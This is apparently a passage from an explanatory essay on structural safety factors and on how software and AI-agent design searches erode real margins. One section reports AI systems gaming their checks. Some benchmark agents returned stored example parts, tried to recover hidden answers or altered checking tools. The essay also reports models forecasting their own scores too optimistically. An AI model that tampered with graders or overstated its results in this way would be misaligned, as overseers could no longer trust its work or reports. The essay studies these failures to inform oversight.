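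The safety factor of 1.5 was only part of the reason the 747SP survived. With a limit of 2.5 g, an aircraft with only the required strength should break at about 3.75 g at its full design weight. The 747SP probably weighed less than that after hours of burning fuel, and it may have been stronger than the rules required.

The same source lists seven airliners that broke up in flight, most of them in storms. In 1966 a Boeing 707 met a gust near Gotemba in Japan that was "considerably in excess of the design limit". In 1991 a Boeing 767 disintegrated over Thailand after an engine's thrust reverser deployed by accident. Zipay and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often a factor of 1.5 is enough. They do show that this factor can save an airplane from a large overload, but only up to a limit.

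The factor helped in the successful cases because the unexpected load was of a kind that engineers had already checked the structure for. Nobody designed the 727 for a spiral dive, but a dive bends the wings, and the wings had a reserve in bending. The factor can also cover errors. In the tests of aircraft components that Thomas reports, about half broke below the required strength. Many of those parts would still have carried their limit load, so the factor would have hidden the mistake in ordinary service. If a misdrilled hole reduces the pump bracket's strength by a fifth, the bracket still holds 13.2 kN, which is enough for a 10 kN load. If the welder leaves out half the weld and the strength falls by half, the bracket breaks under that load.

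Some unforeseen vibrations are also survivable. On the first Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from the igniting boosters had a higher frequency than engineers expected and matched a natural bending frequency of the Orbiter. The Orbiter completed its mission and returned, though inspectors later found a buckled strut. The spare strength only had to withstand a brief pulse, which ended before the motion could build up very far. At Tacoma, the deck kept drawing energy from the wind as it continued to blow.

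To judge whether a safety factor covers a possible surprise, an engineer can ask whether it would appear as a higher load or a lower strength in an existing check, whether it would stop growing, and how large it could become. A heavier pump passes this test, as does an upper bolt that carries 20% more load than calculated. Resonance with the pump fails it, and so does a crack that grows a little each day, because extra strength only delays failure. Engineers have already added checks for most of the surprises they have met in brackets of ordinary shape. An unfamiliar shape may fail in ways that ordinary brackets never have, and the engineer can apply the test only to surprises they think of.

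## Protection against failures nobody foresaw

A chain hung from the ceiling could catch the pump if its bracket broke, whether the cause was a bad weld, fatigue or a vibration that nobody checked. Engineers have several measures like this, which limit the harm from a failure even if nobody has identified its cause. Each still depends on the engineer knowing something other than the cause.

### Risk, uncertainty and lifeboats

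*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety engineering literature into four groups, which can be illustrated with a pump held up by a bracket. Standing the pump on the floor instead is inherently safe design, because the pump then has nowhere to fall. A stronger bracket is a safety reserve, as is any safety factor. A chain that catches the pump if the bracket breaks is "safe fail", which means arranging things so that a failure does little harm. Procedural safeguards are things people do, such as inspecting the bracket every year.

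*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains the value of such measures with a distinction from decision theory. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities of the outcomes, as in roulette, and under uncertainty when they don't, as in choosing between two dinner parties, or when they haven't thought of some of the outcomes. The previous section's p_u, the chance of failure in a mode that nobody checked, falls under uncertainty.

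Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

A small doubt about the calculation is enough to support him. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the real figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher, and the lifeboats cost about $100,000 per life saved. But the 1 in 1,000 is a guess, much like V_R for an untested bracket. The argument also has no natural stopping point, since someone could use it to demand a backup for the lifeboats. The argument is most persuasive when the extra measure is cheap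 and works differently from the thing it backs up.

### Ductility and spare load paths

A ductile part stretches a long way before it breaks, while a brittle one snaps. Suppose two bolts hold the bracket to the wall, each able to carry 9 kN. The engineer assumes they share the load equally, but the wall flexes and the upper bolt takes 80% of it. If the bolts are brittle, the upper one snaps when the total load reaches 11.25 kN, and the lower one then has to carry the whole load and snaps too.

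If the bolts are ductile, the upper one stretches at 9 kN without breaking, and any further load passes to the lower bolt until it also reaches 9 kN. The pair holds the 18 kN the engineer calculated, even though the load was not shared as assumed. Brittle bolts would have to be 60% stronger to hold the same load, and an engineer who assumed an equal split would have no reason to specify them.

The engineer still has to know that the bolts can stretch far enough. Cold can make steel brittle, and a column that buckles gets weaker as it bends. Ductility also gives little protection against repeated loads. The metal at the Comet's window corners stretched and survived a severe pressure test, but cabins of the same design cracked in service.

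Redundancy gives the load another path if one part breaks. The engineer could mount the pump on two brackets like the original, each carrying 5 kN. Together they use about as much metal as one bracket with a safety factor of 3 and have the same total strength. But if the welder forgets a weld on one of them, the other can still hold the pump, whereas a single bracket would fall off the wall.

The remaining bracket can hold the pump alone only if it survives the moment when the other one breaks. Its load doubles from 5 to 10 kN, and the force briefly reaches about 15 kN because the pump drops slightly before the bracket stops it. The bracket yields at 13 kN and breaks at 16.5 kN, so it bends but holds. Someone then has to notice the broken bracket and replace it, because until then the pump hangs from a single bent bracket.

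### Ronan Point

On 16 May 1968 a resident on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London, struck a match to light the stove and ignited leaking gas. The tower consisted of factory-made concrete panels with no frame, so each floor rested on the walls directly below it. According to a case study published by UNC Charlotte, the explosion blew out walls at one corner of the flat. The floors above lost their only support and fell, breaking the floors below one after another down to the ground. Four people died and 17 were injured.

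The explosion was small. Investigators put its pressure below 70 kN/m² and estimated that 21 kN/m² was enough to move the outer wall. A larger safety factor on the weight the walls carried would not have kept them in place, because the gas pushed them sideways.

The tower complied with the building regulations of the time, although the Danish panel system was meant for buildings of no more than six storeys. The tower's designers had allowed for winds of 63 miles per hour, but a wind of 105 miles per hour, which pushes 2.8 times as hard, could be expected at a height of 200 feet about once every 60 years. The public inquiry concluded that strong wind or a fire could also have started a collapse.

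When the corner was rebuilt, gas was banned from the building. That was inherently safe design, but it removed only one of the possible causes. A 1970 amendment to the building regulations addressed all of them by requiring any building of more than four storeys to remain stable, with a reduced safety factor, after losing any one of its defined structural members.

England still uses this approach. For blocks of flats with five to 15 storeys, the UK government's *Approved Document A Structure* (2013) allows designers to tie the floors, columns and walls together by approved methods. Otherwise they should check on paper what would happen if each supporting column or length of wall were removed, one at a time in each storey. After each removal, the building has to remain stable, and the floor area at risk of collapse on any storey must not exceed 15% of that storey or 100 m², whichever is smaller.

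The designer doesn't have to say why the column has gone, whether through a gas explosion, a lorry impact or rust. But if removing a member would cause more damage than the limit allows, the designer has to make it a "key element" that can withstand 34 kN/m². On a wall panel 3 m by 2.5 m, that is a force of 255 kN, about the weight of 26 tonnes. This is again an ordinary strength requirement for a specified load. The specified pressure is 1.6 times the pressure that moved Ronan Point's outer wall, but a stronger explosion could exceed it.

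Removing one member at a time is also a poor test of how a building would withstand an event that destroys several at once, as an explosion in a corner flat can. A tower as tall as Ronan Point now falls into a higher class of building, for which the UK government wants a systematic assessment of the normal hazards that designers can reasonably foresee, together with any abnormal ones. The safety of the tallest buildings therefore still depends partly on identifying hazards in advance.

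### Cracks that inspectors can find

Airplane manufacturers assume that cracks will appear and make sure mechanics find them in time. The FAA has required this method, called damage tolerance, for new types of airplane since 1978, according to its *Airworthiness standards*. Engineers work out how fast a crack would grow and how much strength the cracked part would have left, and set the inspections accordingly. They don't need to know whether the crack will start from fatigue, corrosion or a careless blow with a tool.

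Suppose the factory's checks miss a defect 1.25 mm long, and the crack that grows from it doubles in length every 3,000 flights. After 18,000 flights the crack is 80 mm long and the part can no longer hold its limit load, which is the eCFR's criterion for large helicopters. If mechanics first inspect the part after 9,000 flights and then every 4,000, they have three chances to find the crack, when it is about 10, 25 and 64 mm long. If they miss a crack one time in ten, they will miss it all three times about one time in 1,000.

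Damage tolerance fails where mechanics can't find a crack before it becomes dangerous. The FAA guidance document *AC 25.571-1D* gives landing gear as an example of structure that may not suit this method. Manufacturers can instead set a safe life for such parts, and airlines retire them before cracks are likely.

Many small cracks can also grow along the same row of rivets and suddenly join up. The FAA does not allow manufacturers to rely on inspections alone for structure prone to this, and they must show that it is unlikely within the airplane's approved life. In a rulemaking, the FAA (1998) called for full-scale fatigue testing to support that claim. Damage tolerance therefore makes it unnecessary to know what will cause a crack, but engineers still have to work out where cracks are likely to appear, as the eCFR requires for large helicopters, and test the whole structure.

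### Containment and exposure

Containment puts a barrier between a failure and the people it could hurt. Hansson describes Sweden's plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, he writes, the whole series of barriers would not be necessary. The clay and rock are there in case the copper fails for a reason the calculation left out.

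The Titanic's hull had sixteen compartments, and four could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 died. The lifeboats helped partly because the ship took more than two and a half hours to sink. They would have saved far fewer people if it had capsized in five minutes.

A barrier has to be strong enough as well as fast enough. If the chain under the pump has no slack, catching a pump that weighs 9 kN puts about 18 kN on it. If the pump first falls 5 cm, and the chain is stiff enough to stretch only 1 mm under the pump's weight, the force reaches roughly 100 kN. A chain chosen with a factor of 3 on the pump's weight would break under that force. The chain can catch the pump after any kind of bracket failure, but only if someone has calculated the fall and sized the chain for it.

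People can also reduce harm by spending less time near the danger, as Todinov recommends in *Reducing risk through segmentation, separation, time and space exposure, inverse states*. If someone is under the pump for only ten minutes a day, and the pump is equally likely to fall at any time, the chance that it hits someone is 1/144 of what it would be if someone always stood there. This holds for any cause of failure that is unconnected with the person's presence. If the pump tends to fall when an operator starts it, most of the benefit is lost.

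The early hour probably saved lives at Ronan Point. The explosion happened at about 5:45 in the morning, and the collapse tore away the living rooms while nearly all the residents were asleep in their bedrooms. Researchers running a drug trial can limit exposure deliberately. If the team at Northwick Park had given TGN1412 to one volunteer and waited a day, it would have harmed one person instead of six, because the reaction appeared within hours. A one-day wait would not catch a drug whose effects take a month to appear.

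### When the parts fail together

A backup bracket, inspection or barrier adds much less protection if the same cause can defeat both it and the original. Engineers call this common-cause failure. When workers dismantled Ronan Point in 1986, the architect Sam Webb found that "not a single joint was correct", and some had less than half the specified mortar (UNC Charlotte). Extra joints made by the same builders would probably have had the same faults.

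The simplest model of common-cause failure uses a number called the beta factor, the share of one part's failures that also affect its twin. It has nothing to do with the reliability index β, so it is written β_C below. If each of two brackets has a chance Q of failing, the chance that both fail is

P_both = [(1 − β_C) × Q]² + β_C × Q

The squared term is the chance that both brackets fail for separate reasons, and β_C × Q is the chance that one cause breaks them both. With three brackets, the squared term becomes a cube. The table assumes that each bracket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and that any one of them can hold the pump alone.

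| β_C | Both of two brackets fail | All of three brackets fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 7% | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

Even a β_C of 2% makes the pair about 20 times more likely to fail than the simple calculation predicts, and a third bracket hardly helps. Adding brackets can't reduce the risk below β_C × Q, just as adding strength can't reduce it below p_u.

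Values like these come from nuclear power plants, which have recorded such failures for decades. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that when motor-driven pumps in US plants fail to start, about 1.1% of the failure events in a group of two involve both pumps. Each such event counts as a failure of both, so about 2% of each pump's failures are shared. For failures caused by the environment, such as heat, debris or vibration, about 3.5% of events involve both pumps, which gives a β_C of roughly 7%.

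The right value therefore depends on the cause of the failure, even though redundancy was supposed to work whatever the cause. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it makes β_C harder to estimate, even for equipment that has run for decades. A bracket of an entirely new shape has no failure records, and any flaw in the shape will be in every copy.

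Engineers can lower β_C by making the backup different from the original. The chain has a different shape from the bracket, hangs from the ceiling instead of the wall and doesn't depend on the same weld, so a mistake in the bracket's design or manufacture probably wouldn't affect the chain. A fire in the pump room could still weaken both.

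## What automated design search does to a safety margin

Software can generate thousands of bracket shapes, run the same strength calculation on each and keep the lightest one that passes. The track record of the 1.5 factor comes from designs that people drew, usually after comparing a handful of options. The factor has to cover more when a search picks the design, because the search favours designs whose strength the calculation overestimates and removes strength that no check requires.

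### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose software produces 1,000 brackets of the same weight, all of which would break at 15 kN. It predicts each bracket's strength with a calculation whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10%. It then keeps the bracket with the highest predicted strength. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen bracket's predicted strength is on average 19.9 kN, 32% more than its real strength.

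The bracket only has to hold 15 kN, so the software thins the plate until its calculated strength is exactly 15 kN. If the calculation is still 32% too high, the real bracket breaks at 15 ÷ 1.324 = 11.3 kN. The limit load is 10 kN, so a nominal safety factor of 1.5 leaves a real reserve of about 1.13. After a search through a million brackets, the reserve would be about 1.01, which leaves almost nothing for a heavier pump or a poor weld.

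The calculation's errors cancel out over all 1,000 brackets, but the software picks a bracket partly because the calculation greatly overstates its strength. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In the earlier reliability example, a bracket that just meets the factor of 1.5 has a typical strength of 18 kN and fails about once in 1,000 cases. If the calculation overstates its strength by 32%, the typical strength is only 13.6 kN, and about 1 in 30 fails.

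Independent errors are the worst case. If the calculation treats the wall as rigid, every bracket that bolts to the wall has much the same error, and choosing between them does not favour it. Write ρ for the share of the error variance that all candidates have in common, σ for the size of the error, and m for the average height of the best of N draws, in standard deviations. The real reserve left by a nominal factor F is then roughly

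F ÷ (1 + m × σ × √(1 − ρ))

The table uses F = 1.5 and σ = 10%.

| Candidates compared | m | No shared error | Half the variance shared | 90% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

A search that only shifts a bolt hole by a few millimetres belongs near the right-hand column, because any mistake in the theory affects all the candidates alike. A search that compares plates, lattices and branching shapes belongs further left. Even with 90% of the variance shared, the calculation can be wrong by 9 or 10% for every candidate at once, as it could be for a single bracket drawn by hand.

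The curse is also weaker when the candidates differ in strength, because part of the winner's lead is real. If true strengths vary by 10% and the errors are also 10%, half of the lead is real, and a search through 1,000 brackets leaves a reserve of about 1.26. Smith and Winkler suggest moving each estimate towards a typical value before comparing, and moving less reliable estimates further. Here the engineer would count only half of each bracket's predicted lead over the average. That works if the engineer knows the size of the errors, which for an untested shape is again a guess.

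The calculation also has larger errors for some candidates than for others. Suppose all the brackets are equally strong, but 900 are ordinary plates with errors of 10% and 100 are unusual shapes with errors of 30%. The best ordinary plate looks about 32% too strong and the best unusual shape about 75% too strong, so the software nearly always picks an unusual shape, where the calculation is least reliable. If that shape is thinned until its calculated strength is 15 kN, it breaks at about 8.6 kN, below the limit load.

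A separate check of the chosen bracket can expose the problem. A second calculation whose errors are independent of the first's would on average give the true strength of the thinned bracket in the original example, 11.3 kN, and loading one in a laboratory would show the same. The check must not be part of the search, though. If the software runs the second calculation on 100 equally strong candidates and keeps the one with the best result, the calculation will overstate its strength by about 25%.

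### Several limits at once

A person who designs a bracket usually makes it much stronger than required against some failure modes, because plate comes in standard thicknesses and the welder makes every weld the same size. Software that can vary every dimension removes this hidden safety, because strength beyond what a check requires only adds weight.

Suppose a bracket has five failure modes. In a hand-drawn version, one mode just meets the requirement, with a failure chance of about 0.1%, and the other four have so much spare strength that they hardly matter. In the version from the search, all five just meet it. If strength varies by 10% independently in each mode and the same load acts on all of them, the chance that at least one gives way is about 0.3%, even though both versions have the same safety factor.

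Software that automates the reliability calculation may not catch this. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a written problem into a reliability index, using a conventional solver for the calculations. The system handles one failure mode at a time, and they leave combinations to future work. Given the five modes separately, such a system would return about 0.1% for each.

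Many structures can tolerate a tripled risk, but buckling modes can also weaken each other. Suppose a square steel tube is 4 m long, hinged at both ends, and has 800 mm² of steel in its cross-section. Widening the tube with the same amount of steel makes it resist bowing better, but its thinner walls ripple more easily. A tube 90 mm wide bows at about 140 kN, and its walls would ripple only at more than twice that load. At 106 mm wide, with walls 1.9 mm thick, the tube bows and ripples at about the same load, 193 kN. Software that maximises the lower of the two loads will choose the 106 mm tube, whose calculated strength is 38% higher.

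No real tube is perfectly straight. The side on the inside of the bow carries more compression, so in the 106 mm tube it starts to ripple below 193 kN. A rippled wall has less than half its earlier stiffness against further load, so the tube bows more, which compresses that side further. The 90 mm tube avoids this because it fails by bowing long before its walls are at risk of rippling. The 106 mm tube fails below its calculated strength, by an amount that depends on small defects the search did not consider.

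In 1972 J. M. T. Thompson described optimization as a generator of structural instability. In a thin-walled column, bowing along the length and rippling in the walls can interact and reduce the column's strength. Eurocode 3 accounts for this in ordinary columns by counting only part of the wall's area in the buckling formula. A search that applies separate formulas for bowing and rippling omits this correction, and an unfamiliar shape may have modes that interact in ways no code covers. Each mode may have a safety factor of 1.5 when checked alone, but their interaction reduces the actual factor below 1.5.

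### Agents that repair their own designs

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, tested a system in which language-model agents design structures and a separate program checks them. An agent proposes dimensions, a finite-element program calculates the stresses and deflections, and a checker compares these with code limits. If the design fails, the agent receives a list of the violations and their sizes and tries again, up to ten times. Once a design passes, the system scores it for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the score is low, the agent proposes three alternatives, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

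The test set had 44 cases: simply supported beams, cantilevers, continuous beams, trusses and frames. With the feedback, the share of designs that complied with the code rose from 56.8% to 98.6%, and the average design used 5.8% less material. The average reserve in the tightest check, across all the designs, fell from about 10.4 to 6.7.

Those two average reserves are much larger than the factors in the rest of this subject, and they are a little misleading. Without feedback, 25 of the 44 cases (56.8%) passed. If the other 19 had a reserve of at most 1 in the check they failed, the 25 that passed must have averaged more than 17. The agents had made some structures far stronger than needed and others too weak. The feedback loop strengthened the weak ones and trimmed the strong ones, which makes the whole set safer in the modes that the program checks. However, a set with an average reserve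 of 6.7 can still include designs that only just pass.

Luo and colleagues name checks for static deflection, stress, the slenderness of compressed truss members, and compliance with detailing rules. They describe none for fatigue, earthquakes or connections, although nearly all the failures in the old tests of aircraft components occurred at joints. Their models are also flat and linear, so the analysis cannot show a beam twisting out of its plane. A beam with a reserve of 17 in bending might well have survived such twisting by accident. When the loop trims that beam, its reserve against unchecked failure modes also shrinks, and the loss would not appear in the results.

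Two other experiments suggest that compliance depends almost entirely on the checker. The system has rules to stop an agent from sacrificing safety for economy, such as one that forbids smaller sections when the safety score is below 75. On nine cases, removing those rules left compliance at 100% and the overall score almost unchanged, whereas removing the repair loop cut compliance to 71.1%. Replacing the language model, DeepSeek V4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also left compliance at 100%, though on only five cases. A better model would therefore not necessarily add the missing checks, because the loop rewards it only for passing the existing ones.

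The optimizer's curse has little effect in this system. The finite-element program came within 1 to 3% of reference solutions on ten standard cases, and the best of three candidates with a 3% error would look only about 2.5% too strong. The loop also changes dimensions but not layout, which limits what it can repair. Six of the 440 runs ended in a non-compliant design, and all six were frames with a poor basic layout. The system marked these designs as failed and left them to the engineer. Luo and colleagues want to let the loop change the layout too. It could then repair such frames, but it would also be working on structures for which a 3% error is much harder to guarantee.

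### Buildings and aircraft the agents had not seen

An agent that designs against a set of example cases may produce something that works only on those cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a design's performance carries over to other cases. It has 26 long engineering tasks, including software and scientific computing, and fourteen AI models attempted each task eight times. The agents could work with some example cases, but a separate program graded their final work on hidden ones. A score of 0 is the starting design's score, and 100 is an estimate of what is achievable.

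Two of the tasks concern physical structures. In one, the agent improves a procedure that sizes reinforced-concrete frames. Its score depends on cost, provided the frames pass the structural and detailing checks of the Brazilian concrete code. In the other, the agent designs a small electric aircraft, which a simulator then flies on autopilot.

| | Concrete buildings | Electric aircraft |
|---|---|---|
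| Hidden cases | Ten buildings of 6 to 20 storeys, of the same kind as the provided ones | 34 flights on three missions, with wind, build and mechanism conditions that differ by design |
| Average score on provided cases | 27.9 | 42.3 |
| Average score on hidden cases | 24.8 | 29.1 |
| Difference | 3.1 | 13.2 |

The concrete designs performed about as well on new buildings as on the provided ones, while the aircraft did much worse in new conditions. That matches how design codes work, since evidence from old cases carries over to similar new ones. But the small difference for concrete may make the agents look better than they are. Cole and colleagues compared six models with the best-known designs for the same buildings and found that the agents lost about 11 points more between provided and hidden buildings than those designs did. Building size accounted for about half of that excess.

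The concrete task also shows a small optimizer's curse. From each model's eight attempts, the researchers took the one that scored best on the provided buildings and the one that scored best on the hidden buildings, then graded both on 16 further buildings. The attempt with the best hidden score did about 3 points worse there than the one with the best provided score, so part of its lead on the hidden buildings had been luck in the grading.

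Agents on the aircraft task could not run the simulator that would grade them. They had a parts catalogue, bench measurements, their own physics models and twelve practice flights. In a separate experiment, 144 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on this task all used their twelve flights and typically submitted 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours left. One agent explained that it had "no flight tests remaining, so more changes would be hard to validate". That is a sensible reason to stop, and it means the search was limited by the number of flight tests rather than by computing time.

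The agents predicted poorly how well their work would hold up. Each model read the log of its own runs and forecast their hidden scores. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by an average of 21 points across all the tasks they forecast, not just buildings and aircraft. They expected scores to drop 5.5 points between provided and hidden cases, but the measured drop was 18. Their 80% ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs. A safety margin based on an agent's own estimate of the uncertainty in its untested design would probably be much too small.

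More checking did not help either. The researchers had agents spend another hour on finished concrete designs and on finished work from a software task. They told some agents to test every change against the current version on the provided cases and to keep the original if nothing was better. Those agents resubmitted the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% without the instruction, but their hidden scores were no better. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases had stayed level or risen. The agents could not learn about conditions outside those cases by repeating the same checks.

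These results don't measure physical safety. The graders are programs, nobody built the buildings or flew the aircraft, and Cole and colleagues warn that simulated performance is no substitute for real life. They also chose tasks on which AI models did badly, so the low scores don't represent ordinary engineering work. The differences between provided and hidden cases are more informative, because a real structure will differ from the cases in its calculations in at least as many ways.

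### Designs that exploit the check

In the bracket example, the error in the design's favour arose by chance in the calculation, and the software came across it by comparing many candidates. A search that improves a design step by step can enlarge such an error, because it keeps changes that raise the score, including those that do so by increasing the error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, many of them by exploiting a flaw in the test.

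In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, and left out the capacitors that normally set its rhythm. The algorithm rewired real transistors on a board, measured the output for two milliseconds at a time and rewarded a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory.

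That circuit had passed a physical test, with no simulator involved. But the test was too short to show the fluctuation, and the room happened to contain the signal. In a place without computers, the circuit would have had nothing to amplify. Stronger components would not have turned it into an oscillator, so a safety factor on any of them would not have helped.

Simulators offer more errors to exploit, since their physics is only approximate. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which simulated players learned hide-and-seek. The simulator let players push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on boxes and "surf" to the hiders' shelters. The hiders learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at exactly the angle that sent them through the wall. The programmers had not noticed either flaw, and it took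 a long search to find them.

Engineers increasingly replace slow simulations with fast models trained on examples, which have the same weakness more severely. In a 2018 experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. The player learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, which did not work in the real game. The trick worked in the imitation because the player had reached situations far from the training examples, where the network's predictions were wrong. A search for new bracket shapes using a learned strength model would move toward unfamiliar shapes for the same reason.

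This can also happen in structural design with ordinary software. De Havilland's figure for the stress near the Comet's windows was an average, and the peak was much higher. A finite-element model with coarse elements averages stress in a similar way. Software that shapes a part to lower the reported stress can do so by spreading the load or by concentrating the peak in a spot too small for the elements to resolve. If the peak exceeded the reported stress by the same ratio as in the Comet, it would be 1.54 times the reported stress, enough to cancel a safety factor of 1.5 in a brittle part and to start fatigue cracks early in a ductile one. The engineer can find the hidden peak by reanalyzing the final shape with finer elements.

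Software can also produce designs that violate requirements nobody wrote down. Simulations of walking robots normally stop when the robot's body drops below a set height. When Batra and colleagues removed that limit in 2024, the simulated robot fell over and learned to slide on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. An automated search for a bracket design might place a bolt where no spanner can reach it, or make a wall so thin that it dents when someone leans a ladder on it. Human designers avoid such flaws without thinking of them as requirements, so the checks rarely cover them.

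Recent agents occasionally try to beat the grader. Cole and colleagues reviewed all 2,912 of their benchmark runs and found deliberate attempts in 38, or 1.3%. In ten of these, agents asked to reconstruct a part from its drawings returned a stored example part or a piece cut from one. Others tried to recover the hidden answers or altered the checking tools. Tampering never raised a score, because the final grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code.

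A separate grader protects against tampering, but it does not catch a design that exploits errors in the grader's physics. The hidden flights on the aircraft task varied the wind and the build, but all ran in the same simulator. If that simulator understated drag for some unusual wing, the wing would do well in all 34 flights, and only a real flight could reveal the mistake.

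## Rules that would demand extra conservatism of AI-generated designs

An overseer who can't judge AI-generated designs might demand extra conservatism of them, because they can check it without understanding the design. Suppose a building official receives a pump bracket designed by software, with 300 pages of analysis that nobody in the office can follow. The official can still measure the plate with calipers and check the thickness and steel grade against a table. The check takes minutes, however long the software searched, and the result doesn't depend on whether the official trusts the designer.

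A safety factor is harder to check than a thickness. The margin of safety is a simple division, but the allowable load in it comes from a calculation. If the designer's software did that calculation, the official has checked only the division. The strength calculation for the hall column fits on a page, so anyone can redo it, but a branching titanium bracket needs a finite element model that involves thousands of choices.

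An overseer could accept only designs within the scope of a design code, require a larger safety factor for every AI-generated design, raise the factor for designs further from tested ones, or require the design software to be pessimistic.

### Accepting only designs within a code's scope

Restricting AI to designs that a code covers limits the risk of familiar failures in familiar structures. This approach relies on the code listing every property that matters and on the new design being typical of its family of structures.

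A search can undermine the second assumption while still complying with the code. The calibration studies showed that members that only just meet a code can have a reliability index β anywhere from 1.5 to more than 7. Taken at face value, a β of 1.5 means a chance of failure of about 1 in 15. Human designers choose a layout for many reasons, so their buildings use members from the whole range. Software that looks for the cheapest compliant structure will tend to favour the members with the least reserve, so the average building could become less safe even if every building met the code.

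Regulators already limit some methods to certain designs. When the FAA accepted an updated industry standard for small airplanes, it allowed simplified load calculations only for certain smaller, slower airplanes, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. Electric airplanes and seaplanes need additional consideration, and manufacturers can propose other methods.

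Designs outside the scope need individual approval, which is slow. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* describes this problem for electric aircraft that take off vertically. In December 2025 a House subcommittee chairman said that none of them yet had a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. A bill that passed a Senate committee in July 2026 would require the FAA to set out expected timelines for such approvals.

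Codes eventually cover new designs. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports a proposal to add frequently used approvals to the rules for large airplanes. That works when many manufacturers want the same new feature, but software that proposes a different shape for every job may never repeat one often enough for a committee to write a rule about it.

### A larger factor for every design

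Requiring a safety factor of 3 instead of 1.5 limits the risk from errors in the strength calculation, as long as the errors are smaller than the extra margin and concern a failure mode that somebody checks.

The optimizer's curse increases the required factor. After a search through 1,000 brackets with independent errors of 10%, the nominal factor has to be 1.5 × 1.324 ≈ 2.0 to leave a real reserve of 1.5. With errors of 30%, it has to be about 3.0, or about 3.7 if the search covers a million brackets.

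The number of candidates matters less than the size of the errors. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that the amount by which the winning candidate is overstated grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number compared. An overseer who knows the size of the errors therefore needs only a rough idea of how many candidates the software compared. But for an untested shape, the size of the errors is a guess. The proof also assumes that the errors average zero, which is false for a coarse finite element model that always understates the peak stress.

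A uniform factor also applies the same margin to a plate bracket and a lattice. The plate needs extra metal to cover uncertainty that hardly applies to it, while the lattice may still have too little. Since the lattice faces no additional penalty, the factor does not steer the search toward tested shapes. No factor can reduce the total risk below p_u, the chance of failure in a mode that nobody checked.

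### A factor that grows with distance from tested designs

The builders of the Conway and Menai railway tubes raised their safety factor because the design principle was new. An overseer could turn that judgment into a formula that raises the required safety factor the further a design is from the nearest tested one.

Suppose the tested brackets vary in plate thickness with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and in reach from the wall with a standard deviation of 20 mm. For each property, the overseer divides the difference between the new bracket and the nearest tested bracket by that property's standard deviation. The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two results. A new bracket that is 2 mm thinner than the nearest tested bracket and reaches 40 mm further from the wall has d = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8.

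The overseer then needs a rule for how uncertainty about strength grows with distance. Suppose each unit of distance d adds 10%, so that V_R = √(0.10² + (0.10 × d)²). The reliability formula then gives the safety factor needed to keep β at 3.1, with the load still varying by 20%.

| Distance d | Scatter of strength, V_R | Required factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
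| 3 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 4.1 |

The 10% is invented for the example, but an overseer could estimate the real figure by leaving out some tested brackets, predicting their strength from the rest, and measuring how the error grows with distance. The estimate is reliable only within the range of the tests.

The formula assumes that a design is more likely to behave unexpectedly the further its measured properties are from those of tested designs. Suppose a tested bracket 8 mm thick has a natural frequency of 40 Hz and supports a pump that turns 50 times a second. The natural frequency rises with the 1.5th power of the thickness, so a 9.3 mm bracket would have a natural frequency of 50 Hz, matching the pump. This thicker bracket is only 1.3 units away and needs a factor of 1.7, but the pump's 1 kN shaking force puts about 25 kN on it, compared with less than 2 kN on the tested bracket.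 A bracket with a much wider base plate could be three units away and safer than anything tested, yet it would need a factor of 2.4.

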